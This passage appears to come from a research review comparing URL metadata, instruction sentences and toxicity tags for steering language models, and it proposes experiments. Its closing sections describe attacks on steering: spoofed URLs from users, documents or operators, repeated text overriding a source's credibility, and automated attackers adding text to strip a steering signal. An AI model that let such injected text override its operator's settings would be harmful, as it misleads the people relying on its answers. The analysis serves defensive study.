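Most of the effect comes from the prompt. The standard models reached 78% of the full switching rate at 1 billion parameters and 89% at 3 billion, although they were never trained on articles with these fields above them. Metadata training added 1.74 and 2.77 percentage points, or about 30 and 47 more pairs out of 1,700. Each gain is about twice its standard error if the two models' results are treated as independent. The true standard error is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions, but each figure comes from a single pretraining run.

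Even the best model chose the right answer from all four options for both countries in only about 9% of pairs at 3 billion parameters and 2% at 1 billion. On the more lenient switching measure, a model that ranked the two answers at random in every prompt would switch correctly 25% of the time. Real models mostly stick with one answer, so random ranking is a poor baseline for them. A count of switches in the wrong direction would show how much of the 24% reflects knowledge, but the published results don't include one.

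Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the benefit of metadata training grows with model size. The evidence is thin, because the gains for the two model sizes differ by only one point and the models were given different prompts. The smaller model's prompt lettered the options and gave the country first as a two-letter code, while the larger model's prompt listed the options with dashes and gave the country's full name first.

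### What the MAPLE prompt contained

The question prompts contained much more than a URL. For Sri Lanka, the researchers invented the address www.globalfactcheck.org/lk and listed below it the country, the continent and a title introducing facts about Sri Lanka. The smaller model's prompt then included the sentence "This question is about Sri Lanka", and the larger model's prompt included an instruction to answer for Sri Lanka and no other country.

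A user with no interest in metadata would write much the same thing. The standard models could use the country and continent names without special training, which probably explains why the prompt produced most of the effect. The switching results are therefore good evidence about how telling a model which country is meant changes its output, but only indirect evidence about URLs. A separate ablation, covered in the next section, tests the URL without the country and continent.

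Results from other developers' models confirm that the prompt can be enough. Given the metadata at test time, the base version of Qwen2.5-3B switched correctly in 25.3% of pairs and Llama-3.2-3B in 16.2%, compared with 25.1% for the 3-billion-parameter MAPLE model. Qwen2.5-3B learned from far more text, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of metadata training for a fixed amount of data. It is more useful to someone choosing between available models, because a stronger ordinary model with a clear prompt did as well as the specialized one.

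The results differ when the prompt has only the metadata fields. Mukherjee and colleagues trained another pair of 1-billion-parameter models, with a different architecture, and measured their perplexity (lower is better) on 1,000 unseen news articles, excluding the metadata tokens.

| | No metadata before the article | Metadata before the article |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without metadata | 9.97 | 9.85 |
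| Trained with metadata | 10.45 | 9.33 |

Here the metadata helped the standard model by 0.12 and the metadata model by 1.12, so training with metadata accounted for 1.00 of the improvement. About half of that only made up for the metadata model's worse predictions without the fields, where it trailed the standard model by 0.48. The Princeton model trained entirely under URLs also did worse on benchmarks without them. When both models had the fields, the metadata model was ahead by 0.52.

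Training therefore mattered much more for predicting articles than for answering questions. One likely reason is that the articles came with bare fields in the exact format of the training data, which the standard model had never learned to use, whereas the questions came with an explanation in English. The tasks also differ in other ways, so testing this directly would require removing the explanatory sentences from the question prompts and rerunning all four conditions.

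### Asking for Wikipedia in words

An instruction can name a source in plain language instead of giving its URL. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added such instructions after questions to see whether models would quote more from Wikipedia. They hoped that models would invent less when drawing on text memorized from a trusted source.

Their measure, the QUIP-Score, is the share of an answer's 25-character sequences that also occur somewhere in a chosen collection of text. For an answer $Y$ and a collection $C$,

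$$\mathrm{QUIP}(Y;C)=\frac{\text{sequences in } Y \text{ that occur in } C}{\text{all sequences in } Y}.$$

A match must be exact for 25 characters, or about five words, so a good paraphrase scores nothing. Whole Wikipedia pages scored 99.9%. Random documents from the Pile, a large mixed training collection, scored 17.0% because common phrases appear in all kinds of text.

Weller and colleagues also read 200 answers to check whether those that quote more are more accurate. They found made-up content in about a fifth of the answers with quoting scores below 50%, but in only 6% of those above 75%. Each band had 50 answers, so 6% is three answers. The pattern could also arise because models both quote more and make fewer mistakes on well-known subjects, in which case pushing a model to quote wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

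The table shows ChatGPT's results on two question sets. Natural Questions contains questions from real searches, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from more than one article. The accuracy columns show each test's usual measure, which is exact match for Natural Questions and word overlap with the correct answer for HotpotQA.

| Instruction after the question | Natural Questions: quoting | Accuracy | HotpotQA: quoting | Accuracy |
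|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 35.7 |
| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3 | 34.8 | 29.2 | 36.6 |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 | 30.4 | 36.2 |
| Go to www.wikipedia.org and find direct quotes | 32.9 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 35.5 |
| A statement that a direct quote from Wikipedia follows | 33.8 | 27.6 | 28.1 | 33.1 |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 | 22.4 | 35.0 |

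The source named in the prompt matters. On Natural Questions, asking for Reddit lowered the overlap with Wikipedia by 6.3 points, while the best wording that asked for Wikipedia raised it by less than that. These opposite effects show that the change did not come merely from adding a sentence to the prompt.

Accuracy changed much less than the amount of quotation. The wording that produced the most quotation raised accuracy by 1.0 point on Natural Questions and 0.5 on HotpotQA, but lowered it by 1.2 on TriviaQA. Text can also resemble Wikipedia and still be wrong. When asked to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about preventing forest fires, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J answered "Only you can see me" without the instruction and "Only you can remember" with it. The explanation after the second answer resembled Wikipedia more closely.

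One of the prompts contains Wikipedia's web address, and it is the closest these studies come to comparing a URL with plain words on an instruction-tuned model. It raised quoting by only 0.1 points on Natural Questions, against 4.2 for the best plain wording, but the two tied on HotpotQA. The comparison is unfair because the address is part of an instruction to visit the site and find quotes, and ChatGPT had no browser in this test. The other prompt that mentions a direct quote has no address, and which of these two prompts does better varies from test to test. Their results give no reason to think that an address inside an instruction has more effect than the site's name.

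The same method worked on other sources. On questions about research abstracts, asking ChatGPT to follow PubMed, a collection of medical research, raised the quoting score from 54.1 to 59.6 and accuracy from 48.2 to 49.6. On US tax cases, naming the tax code raised the quoting score from 4.4 to 13.3 and accuracy from 52 to 55.

The instruction's effect on quoting depended heavily on model size and training. With the best wording, quoting on Natural Questions rose by 15% in relative terms for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, 6% for Koala 7B and 42% for the largest FLAN-T5. Smaller models in the same families gained nothing or quoted less. Weller and colleagues also found that the instruction roughly doubled FLAN-T5's quoting score but barely changed the score of T5, a model of the same size and design without instruction tuning.

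This is an important difference from URL steering, which has worked on base models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Words might still steer a base model, though. Documents rarely contain a question that ends with an instruction, and a base model may continue the text instead of following the instruction. A fairer prompt for T5 would have imitated the top of an encyclopedia page. That kind of prompt needs no metadata training, and nobody seems to have compared it with a URL in a URL-conditioned model.

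A developer can also train a model to quote without being asked. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) does this with a method called Quote-Tuning. The researchers sample several answers to each prompt, rank them by QUIP-Score and train the model to prefer answers that quote more over answers of similar length that quote less. However, the user can then no longer choose the source at inference, and that choice is the main attraction of a URL.

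### Tags for wanted and unwanted text

A URL affects toxicity indirectly, through everything the model has learned about a site. Labeling the training text for toxicity is more direct. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* with two special tokens, one for good text and one for bad. They scored every sentence in the training data with the toxicity classifier Detoxify and put the matching token in front of it. At inference, they started the text with the good token.

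Their models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of 4,096 unprompted samples was 0.0141 for the standard model and 0.0011 for the tagged one, about a thirteenth as much. Gao and colleagues later used the same sampling procedure and classifier for their Wikipedia test. The scores in the two studies aren't comparable because the models and training data differ, but the tag's relative effect is at least as large as the "several-fold" reduction that Gao and colleagues describe for the URL.

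The tag has two advantages over a URL. It precedes every sentence, which Korbak and colleagues found worked substantially better than one tag per document. It also comes from Detoxify, the classifier that later graded the output, so a model could partly learn what Detoxify flags, including its mistakes, and score well for that reason.

The tagged model also did better than the standard model on provocative prompts, and there is no comparable evidence for URLs. OpenAI's InstructGPT generated prompts to draw out toxic text over ten rounds, drawing on those that had worked in earlier rounds. By the end, the tagged model's responses were still up to ten times less toxic than the standard model's, but its toxicity scores kept rising from round to round without leveling off.

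Korbak and colleagues then tested whether the tags could be introduced later in training, by taking standard models that had seen half or nine tenths of the data and adding tags only to the rest. Using tags throughout training always gave better results. In a parallel experiment on personal information, such as names and phone numbers, the score for leaked information was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags in the second half and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth.

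This supports building a control into pretraining, but the models with late tags were also trained on fewer tagged sentences in total, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of more tagged training data. The study also compares tags only with other uses of tags, not with instruction tuning on requests and responses.

### Tags against sentences

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) come closest to directly comparing metadata with plain language, although they used both during pretraining. They scored 2,000-token samples with the Perspective classifier and labeled some of the least and most toxic. For one set of models, the label was a tag, "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5". For another set, it was a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post", chosen at random from a few fixed wordings.

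At inference, the researchers put the non-toxic label, written as either an instruction sentence or a tag, in front of about 100,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and counted how often at least one was toxic. Averaged over four pairs of models, the instruction sentences cut this rate by 61% and the tags by 54%. The researchers conclude that instructions are the better method.

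But the researchers added sentences to 90% of the low-toxicity samples and tags to only 50%, so the two methods had unequal amounts of training. They also trained models with other percentages, which allows the methods to be compared at equal percentages.

| Parameters | Training samples | Share of low-toxicity samples labeled | Reduction with tags | Reduction with sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
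| 357 million | 96 million | 11% | 43.5% | 36.8% |
| 357 million | 96 million | 50% | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| 357 million | 96 million | 90% | 59.9% | 59.3% |
| 357 million | 150 million | 50% | 51.2% | 48.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 96 million | 50% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 150 million | 50% | 57.4% | 58.4% |

When the same share of text was labeled, tags did better in three comparisons and sentences in three. Sentences did better in both of the larger models, perhaps because a larger model makes more use of the words' meaning, but leads of 3.3 points and 1.0 point between single training runs are weak evidence. The share of labeled text mattered far more than the choice between tags and sentences. In the smallest setting, raising that share from 11% to 90% improved results by 16 points with tags and 22 points with sentences.

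The model in this experiment saw the same few sentences millions of times and could have learned them as codes, regardless of their meaning, so they aren't instructions in the sense a chatbot user would understand. Prabhumoye and colleagues didn't test new wordings or requests about anything other than toxicity, and they leave that kind of generalization to future work.

The most useful comparison for URL steering is with CTRL, which Gehman and colleagues tested on the same prompts. CTRL's Wikipedia code lowered the rate of toxic output by only six points on non-toxic prompts, whereas the toxicity sentence lowered it from about 36% to 15% over all prompts. The models, training data and classifier versions differ, and the toxicity labels came from the same classifier that graded the outputs. The gap is still large enough to suggest that, when the model is also given a real prompt, a label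 for the property itself steers the output better than a label for the source.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the property before pretraining and run a classifier over the whole collection, whereas most web collections already come with URLs. A URL also covers properties that nobody thought to label.

The tags worked better when they were less precise. The paper's summary describes them as raw toxicity scores, but every sample in a band had the same number. This banded version reduced toxicity by 36%, while the actual scores, given to two decimal places, reduced it by only 7%. (The main table gives 49.8% for what appears to be the same banded model, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) With exact scores, the model sees each number less often and has to learn that 0.03 and 0.04 mean nearly the same thing. Rare domain names may pose a similar problem, since a model has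 few pages to learn from for each one.

*Steerable by Design* extends this line of work from two preference labels to a large vocabulary of features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many separate components. At inference, the model predicts suitable features as it writes, so users don't need to supply labels, but they can override its predictions.

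### Steering after instruction tuning

Gao and colleagues tested URLs only on base models, while almost everyone uses tuned ones. Tuning could weaken a URL's effect because it teaches the model to answer in one consistent way. Under the probability account, the chat layout would be strong evidence that the next text comes from an assistant, and a URL might do little to change that. Tuning could instead strengthen the effect by making the model more responsive to anything in the prompt that looks like a specification.

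Mukherjee and colleagues tuned the MAPLE models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a smaller set of added ones. For the metadata models, they kept metadata in the tuning examples. Each example had a country, a continent and a web address drawn from a list of ten invented ones, including factquizmaster.com, which the Princeton tests also used.

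Tuning reduced the share of pairs in which the metadata models switched answers correctly from 8.2% to 6.5% at 1 billion parameters, and from 25.1% to 13.6% at 3 billion. Some control therefore remained after tuning, but the larger model lost nearly half of it.

The loss may have occurred because the Alpaca examples had nothing to do with the countries attached to them, which could have taught the model that the fields are irrelevant to the response. A change in the prompts could also explain it. The paper states that the tuned models had the same kinds of prompts as the base models, but the prompt it prints for the tuned models has no sentence explaining which country the question is about.

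The switching results also don't include a tuned standard model with the country in its prompt, which might have done just as well as the tuned metadata model. They compare the tuned metadata model, with metadata in its prompt, to a tuned standard model without any ($d$ against $a$). The standard model's score is zero by construction, so this comparison can't show whether metadata training still made any difference after tuning.

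Results for other developers' models make that plausible. Mukherjee and colleagues gave metadata at test time to ten pairs of base and tuned models. The tuned model switched more often than the base model in five pairs and less often in the other five. Tuning raised the switch rate of Gemma-4-E4B from 2.3% to 23.2% but lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B from 16.2% to 10.6%. Tuning evidently has no consistent effect on how well a model uses metadata. The best tuned models also outperformed the tuned MAPLE models, despite having none of MAPLE's pretraining.

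The far larger model described in *Step 3.5 Flash*, which also had source descriptions in pretraining, would be a much more realistic test case. StepFun, its developer, tuned it on 871,000 examples containing 7.23 billion tokens, equal to about 0.04% of the 17.2 trillion used in pretraining, then used large-scale reinforcement learning. The finished model scored 97.3% on the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, so a model pretrained with source metadata can still be capable after tuning. The report does not test whether a source description still steers the model.

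No published study appears to compare URL steering with an equivalent instruction on an instruction-tuned model. The comparison would require fairly little compute, because the Princeton models are public and tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. Researchers could tune MeCo and the standard model on the same requests, then ask both for the same texts in four ways: with no cue, with en.wikipedia.org, with an instruction to write like a Wikipedia article, and with both the URL and the instruction.

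Researchers would also have to decide where to put the URL. In pretraining it came first in the document, but a tuned model's input starts with chat markers. Putting the URL before those markers keeps its old position but makes the input unlike anything in the tuning data. Putting it inside the user's message fits the chat format, but the model may then discuss it as a link. The experiment should test both positions, since a failure in only one could just mean that the model no longer treated the URL as a label there.

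## How far steering carries over to URLs the model has never seen

A model can learn three things from the URLs in its training data, and only the last two help with a new address. First, it can learn what pages came with one exact site name. What a model knows about boards.4chan.org is mostly of this kind and doesn't extend to any other name. Second, it can learn what words inside addresses predict, for example that pages under names containing "quiz" often put a short answer after a question. Third, it can learn what the format of an address indicates. For example, .edu usually means an American university, .ng means Nigeria, and /2014/09/20/ in a path is probably a date.

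Suppose a short answer follows a question on 70% of pages whose domain name contains "quiz", but on 10% of pages overall. Given the unseen domain factquizmaster.com, a model that had learned only about individual domains would follow a question with a short answer about 10% of the time, while a model that had learned what "quiz" predicts would do so closer to 70% of the time.

Training encourages a model to learn from the words in a URL. Gao and colleagues found that in the DCLM web collection, the most frequent 2% of sites, with more than about 100 documents each, cover 65.1% of the data. The other 98% supply the rest, with too few pages each for the model to learn much about them individually. Every site is also new to the model when its first page appears in training, so a model that can use the words in an unfamiliar name will have a lower loss. This makes it plausible that steering extends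 to new URLs, but doesn't show how strong the effect is.

A model may have seen an invented URL during training. Gao and colleagues describe factquizmaster.com as not a real URL, but they don't report searching the training data for the nine addresses they made up. A name as natural as quizsmart.com could easily belong to a real site.

### How tokens expose the words in a name

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters (or bytes) and repeatedly merges the neighboring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare strings stay split into smaller pieces. Keskar and colleagues used this method for CTRL, with a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens.

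A vocabulary is unlikely to contain "factquizmaster" as one token, so the tokenizer has to assemble it from parts. The merges might go like this:

```
f a c t q u i z m a s t e r
f act qu iz m aster
fact quiz master
```

Few English words contain "tq" or "zm", so a tokenizer is unlikely to merge letters across the boundaries between the three words. The name then shares "fact" with factmonster.com and "quiz" with quizsmart.com. The exact split depends on the tokenizer and the neighboring characters, since some tokenizers join the dot after "www" to the letters that follow it. Other names may split less cleanly. In socialskillsassessment.com, the letters where "skills" meets "assessment" could merge into "sass", leaving "skill", "sass" and "essment".

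The model has one vector for each token, wherever the token occurs. MeCo never trains the model to predict the URL, but the model still learns about "quiz" from documents that contain the word, and that knowledge is available when "quiz" appears in a URL. But many tokenizers have separate tokens for "quiz" after a space and "quiz" inside a longer string, so the model has to learn that the two are related.

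Ordinary language models react to words in URLs. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models would use a tool to open a web page, varying the URL in 14 ways while keeping the page content fixed. When the user made a harmless request for a summary, openly harmful words in the path made the models call the tool less often. For harmful requests, the form of the URL mattered less: the four open-weight models called the tool between 60.9% and 68.5% of the time across the 14 versions. This is only indirect evidence about steering, because opening a page is a different task from continuing a text. Still, it means that a model's response to an invented URL could come from ordinary language ability alone, without metadata conditioning.

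### Names replaced by random strings

Gao and colleagues changed the metadata in several ways and trained a new 1.6-billion-parameter model for each version. They tested every model without URLs after the cooldown.

| Metadata in training | Example | Average score without a URL |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | | 55.7 |
| Domain name (MeCo) | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full URL | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
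| Ending of the domain name | org | 56.2 |
| Most frequent 0.2% of sites only | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.4 |
| Most frequent 2% of sites only | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.3 |
| A random string for each site | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Topic written by another model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |

The ending alone gave half the improvement of the whole domain name, although "org" doesn't distinguish Wikipedia from other .org sites. Gao and colleagues also conclude that rare sites contribute, because the score was lower when they kept only the names of frequent sites. That conclusion is shaky, because naming the top 2% of sites instead of the top 0.2% raised the labeled share of the data from 42% to 65% without raising the score. Either the remaining benefit comes almost entirely from sites with 100 documents or fewer, or these differences between single training runs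 are partly noise.

The random strings keep a site's identity but remove the meaning of its name, so the training gain doesn't require meaningful names. The test prompts contained no URLs, so the result leaves open whether models use the words in URLs. A model trained on real names could learn both which pages belong together and what the words mean, and still score the same as the random-string model if only the grouping improves the benchmark score.

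The random-string model might still be steerable towards sites in its training data. A user who had the researchers' list could look up Wikipedia's string and put it before a prompt. A new site would have no string on the list, and making one up would not help, because it would be no more like the strings for quiz sites than like any others. Gao and colleagues did not test steering on this model. If Wikipedia's string lowered toxicity as much as its name does in MeCo, that would show identity is enough for steering with a familiar site.

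Castillo and colleagues had a related problem with a control that isn't text. Users steer their larger model through 844 units, each of which stands for a group of features, and need a suitable combination of units to request a new concept. The researchers first tried matching a one-sentence description of the concept to the descriptions of the units. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.03 to the combination they obtained from labeled text, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction. Training a correction on other concepts raised the similarity to 0.41. Users couldn't even try this matching with random strings, which have no descriptions, but with real names they can simply write new words.

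### The domain name and the path

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues trained models on separate parts of the URL, tested them with the URL slot empty, and averaged the results over nine tasks.

| Metadata in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 46.7 |
| Full URL | 47.7 |
| Domain name only | 47.2 |
| Path only | 46.9 |
| "https://" only | 46.6 |

They conclude that the domain name and the path provide complementary information, which fits the finding that the full URL did better than either part alone. But they also trained a model with the same five new tokens before every text. These tokens carried no information about the document, yet this model averaged 47.1, more than the path-only model and almost as much as the domain-only model. A gain of 0.2 or even 0.5 points therefore doesn't prove that a model learned anything from the content of the label.

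The two research groups also got different results from adding the URL's path to the domain name. It raised the score by 0.5 points at EPFL and 0.1 at Princeton. The groups used different training data and test software, and EPFL repeats the URL for every piece of a long document. Any of these could explain the difference.

Fan and colleagues also measured the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Across 100 documents, a large share of the attention to the label went to "https://", which is the same for nearly every page and had no benefit on its own. Language models often direct spare attention to a constant token near the start of the text, called an attention sink. Attention weights are therefore a poor guide to which part of a URL affects the output, and "quiz" in an invented name could affect it even if the word received little attention.

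The best evidence that a model uses the words in unseen URLs comes from the training loss. A path normally belongs to a single page, so the model has rarely seen it before and can't rely on recognizing it. Yet the path alone lowered the training loss almost as fast as the full URL did, so the model must have been using words or patterns in strings that were new to it.

However, Fan and colleagues believe the model was mostly copying words from the path, which is easier than what an invented domain requires. The word "quiz" in a domain name has to make short, correct answers more likely, even though those answers needn't contain the word. The loss result is therefore good evidence that a new path can steer the topic, but weak evidence that a new domain name can steer accuracy or tone.

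### Countries and a continent left out of training

A news site's URL often shows where the site is based. Mukherjee and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on news articles labelled with different combinations of URL, country and continent. Perplexity on unseen articles was nearly as low with the URL alone as with all three labels. The country or continent alone helped less, and adding either to the URL changed perplexity little.

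Of 15.6 million training URLs, 42.7% contained some kind of country code, and 35.4% had a national ending such as .ng or .ie. Nearly all of those endings matched the article's country label. Only 1.8% of URLs contained a sign of the continent.

The URL did better than the country label on perplexity, even though the label gives the country for every article and more than half of the URLs have no country code. Part of the URL's advantage must therefore come from something other than geography, such as the style of a particular newspaper or headline words in the path. So the perplexity result doesn't quite establish Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion that the URL carries most of the geographic signal.

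A separate test shows more directly that the model gets geography from the URL. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify an article's country from the model's internal activations. Accuracy was 89.5% for the model with URLs and 52.0% for the one without metadata. Since fewer than half of the training URLs contain a country code, the model may also have learned where individual newspapers are based. But some of the accuracy could come from a simpler pattern, that a URL without a country code is more likely to be American.

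The researchers also tried six short prompts whose continuation depends on the country, such as "football" leading to "quarterback" or "striker". With URL metadata, the model's predictions differed between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the expected word had an average rank of 64 among the possible next tokens, compared with 201 for the model without metadata. This is direct evidence of steering, but a word ranked 64th is still unlikely, and six prompts are a very small sample. The experiment also doesn't compare familiar newspapers with new ones.

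The main test of the MAPLE models used invented URLs but gave the country and continent beside them. Masking the country code in the URL left accuracy closer to the result with full metadata than to the result with none. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a sign that the rest of the URL also contributes. But the description of the mask suggests that the country and continent labels stayed in place, and if so, they could explain the result just as well.

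In the experiment closest to a test on an unseen group of URLs, the researchers trained models on three of the four continents, with and without metadata, and tested them on the missing continent and on a mixture of all four. Perplexity was higher in every case than for the global model trained on all four, so adding metadata didn't make up for the missing text.

An unseen URL can't supply facts missing from the training data. A model trained without African news may guess from .ke that an article is Kenyan, but the ending doesn't give it the names of Kenyan ministers or newspapers. Leaving out American news did the least harm, apparently because the remaining articles covered many of the same topics. When the researchers grouped the test articles by the model's internal activations, the continents were mixed together, and the largest group was 43% American and 37% European.

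The experiment compares a model trained without a continent's articles with one trained on them, so it doesn't show whether URLs from the missing continent still had some effect. To measure steering, the researchers would need to give the three-continent model the same African articles with and without their URLs. If the URLs lowered perplexity, the model would be getting useful information from addresses whose sites and national endings were new to it. Removing the URL paths would then show how much of the effect came from copying the headlines in them.

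### CTRL's invented links

Keskar and colleagues showed most clearly that changing one part of a URL can produce a matching change in the text. They made up URLs in the style of CTRL's training data and changed the date, the site or the section.

| Invented link | What CTRL wrote |
|---|---|
| cnn.com/2007/09/20/us-president-meets-british-pm | George W. Bush meets Tony Blair |
| cnn.com/2014/09/20/us-president-meets-british-pm | Barack Obama meets David Cameron |
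| cnn.com/2018/09/20/us-president-meets-british-pm | Donald Trump and Theresa May meet for the first time |
| cnn.com/09/20/2018/star-spotted | Astronomers discover an unusual object |
| etonline.com/09/20/2018/star-spotted | An actress is seen in New York |
| cnn.com/style/09/20/2018/george-clooney-interview | George Clooney on his acting career |
| cnn.com/politics/09/20/2018/george-clooney-interview | George Clooney on the Trump administration |

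The model named the right president for the date in each URL, and the site determined whether "star" meant one in the sky or a celebrity in Manhattan. Other details were less reliable. The model named Tony Blair as British prime minister in September 2007, but Gordon Brown had replaced him in June. It also described a later meeting between Trump and May as their first, though they had first met in January 2017, well before the date in the link.

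The links were new, but CTRL almost certainly knew CNN, a major news site, from training. The samples are therefore evidence that CTRL could use dates, sections and headline words in an unseen path, but they don't show what it would do with an unseen domain name.

Keskar and colleagues published one sample per link and did not measure how often the text matched it. If they used the nearly deterministic sampling their paper recommends, random variation would explain less of the difference between samples, but they could still have chosen the most striking examples. They also did not compare the results with a standard model's. Any capable language model would probably write about Obama after a line containing "CNN", "2014" and "US president", because those words are common in ordinary text about him.

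### The missing control

No published study appears to have compared familiar and unfamiliar domain names in a way that separates a site's identity from the words in its name. Such an experiment would put four kinds of text before the same questions:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Seen domain | URL: www.factmonster.com |
| Unseen domain with suggestive words | URL: www.factquizmaster.com |
| Unseen domain without meaning | URL: www.drolbanetivu.com |
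| The same suggestive words as plain text | fact quiz master |

Prompts with no added text would be the baseline. Existing results don't make this comparison. Gao and colleagues tested a real trivia site without worked examples and invented quiz sites with five examples, while Fan and colleagues steered only with real sites. The EPFL topic labels are plain words, but that model had trained on the same labels, so they can't replace the plain-text condition.

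The possible outcomes have quite different meanings:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The seen domain helps, and neither unseen domain does | Steering depends on the identity of sites in the training data |
| The seen and suggestive domains help, and the meaningless one doesn't | The model can use the words in a new name |
| All three domains help about equally | The URL line itself helps, perhaps because the prompt then looks like the training data |
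| Plain text helps as much as the suggestive domain | The words help, and writing them as an address adds nothing |
| The suggestive domain helps more than plain text | The model has learned to treat words in an address as a description of the page |
| The suggestive domain helps more than the seen one | A name written for the task can describe it better than a real site's name does |

More than one of these could be true. For example, the suggestive domain might do better than the meaningless one but worse than the real trivia site, which would mean that the words in a URL steer the model and that familiarity with the site adds to the effect. The experiment would also need a standard model for comparison. If that model gained as much from factquizmaster.com as MeCo did, invented URLs would just be an unusual form of prompting.

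*Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) describes a way to build meaningless names from compatible syllables, which gives pronounceable names such as "klarbu" and avoids ones like "klrb". For URLs, researchers should also match the number of tokens and keep "www" and ".com" the same, so that length and form don't differ between conditions. They would need to search the training metadata to confirm that it contains the seen domains and none of the others.

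Testing twenty names per condition would give a much better idea of the typical effect than testing one, which might happen to work well or badly. Some of the suggestive names should evoke unreliable content, such as jokes or rumors. If those names lowered accuracy while quiz names raised it, the meaning of the words would explain the effect far more convincingly than the presence of a URL.

Zero-shot CommonsenseQA is a good place to start because the real trivia site had its largest effect there. If 20% of the results on 1,000 questions changed between two addresses, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points. That would be small enough to detect a six-point difference between the suggestive and meaningless names, but not a half-point difference.

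The same setup could test where in an address a word must appear to affect the output. *ClaimMirage* (2026), a study of how language models judge whether a domain name is a threat, compares matching words inside the registered name and in a subdomain to its left. A steering test could likewise compare drolbanequiz.com with quiz.drolbane.com. Patterns in a URL's form, like its ending, need a separate test, such as comparing drolbanetivu.edu with drolbanetivu.com. The name is meaningless in both, so a more academic continuation under .edu would have to come from what the model has learned about that ending.

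## Spoofed URLs and conflicting text

A URL in a prompt doesn't prove where the text came from, because anyone who can write part of the prompt can include a URL, and nothing checks that the text came from that site.

Spoofing, which means giving a false URL to gain its effect, is technically the same operation as URL steering. Four things can go wrong, and they harm different people:

| Failure | Who causes it | Who is harmed |
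|---|---|---|
| Later text outweighs the URL | Whoever writes that text, or the model itself | The operator who chose the URL |
| A user supplies a false URL | The user | The operator, whose settings no longer hold |
| A document the model reads contains a false URL | The document's author | The person relying on the answer |
| An operator picks a reputable address to make false text look credible | The operator | The readers |

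### When the text outweighs the URL

In the earlier worked example, a hostile opening undid most of the effect of an encyclopedia's URL. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in a URL-conditioned model, but there is better evidence on whether a source's name or repeated text influences chat models more.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight chat models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth, and each came with an invented source. Eleven of the 13 models favored both government agencies and newspapers over both private individuals and social media accounts. The models had never seen these sources, so they must have responded to the kind of name, such as "Herald" or "Civil Registry", as they must with an invented URL.

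The researchers then showed the social media table twice, under the same account name. All 13 models switched to the repeated claim, and answer probabilities shifted by an average of 30 percentage points. When two accounts shared a single table, so the claim appeared only once, the shift was 6 points and the models still favored the government source. Telling the models to judge credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

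A single URL line at the top of a long prompt could lose its influence in a similar way, although choosing between two claims is a different task from continuing a document. To reduce the problem, Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answers with and without repetition, and added a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between a government source and an unattributed claim, this cut the effect of repetition by 79% and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source.

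### A control channel that the text cannot write to

Castillo and colleagues went further and moved the control signal out of the text, to keep conflicting text from overriding it. Their models, Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M, each have an encoder, which reads a list of features describing the next stretch of text, and a decoder, which writes that text using the encoder's output. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so the prompt cannot change the encoder's output for a given list of features.

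A separate channel is useless if the model learns to ignore it. Let $C$ be the text so far, $Y$ the next segment and $F$ its features. The lowest possible average loss is the entropy $H(Y \mid C)$ without the features and $H(Y \mid C, F)$ with them. The difference,

$$I(Y;F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F),$$

measures how much the features add to what the text already reveals. The larger it is, the more the model gains in training by using the channel. A URL probably does badly on this measure after the first few paragraphs of an article, because by then the text itself has made the source and subject fairly clear.

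The researchers kept the difference large in two ways. They supplied new features for every segment of roughly 256 tokens, much as Korbak and colleagues placed a preference tag before every sentence. They also cut the training documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffled the continuations. After a cut, the features predicted the next segment well, while the earlier text predicted it poorly. In ordinary URL training, the URL and the earlier text don't conflict in this way.

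To test steering, Castillo and colleagues had the models answer ordinary requests while also expressing an unrelated concept. The comparison models were Pythia-2.8B, which they tuned on the same ordinary conversations, and two much more heavily trained chat models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B. They steered the comparison models with instructions in the prompt, a small fine-tune for each concept, or changes to internal activations. They also trained two more versions of Pythia to follow steering requests in the prompt.

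Automated attackers then added text to each request to remove the concept while keeping the answer fluent. The table shows scores for the concept's presence, from 0 to 2, averaged across 50 concepts. The attacker in these results could see only the replies.

| Model | Form of the steering signal | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Separate channel, features from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% |
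| Mancelle-3B | Separate channel, features from a one-sentence description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% |
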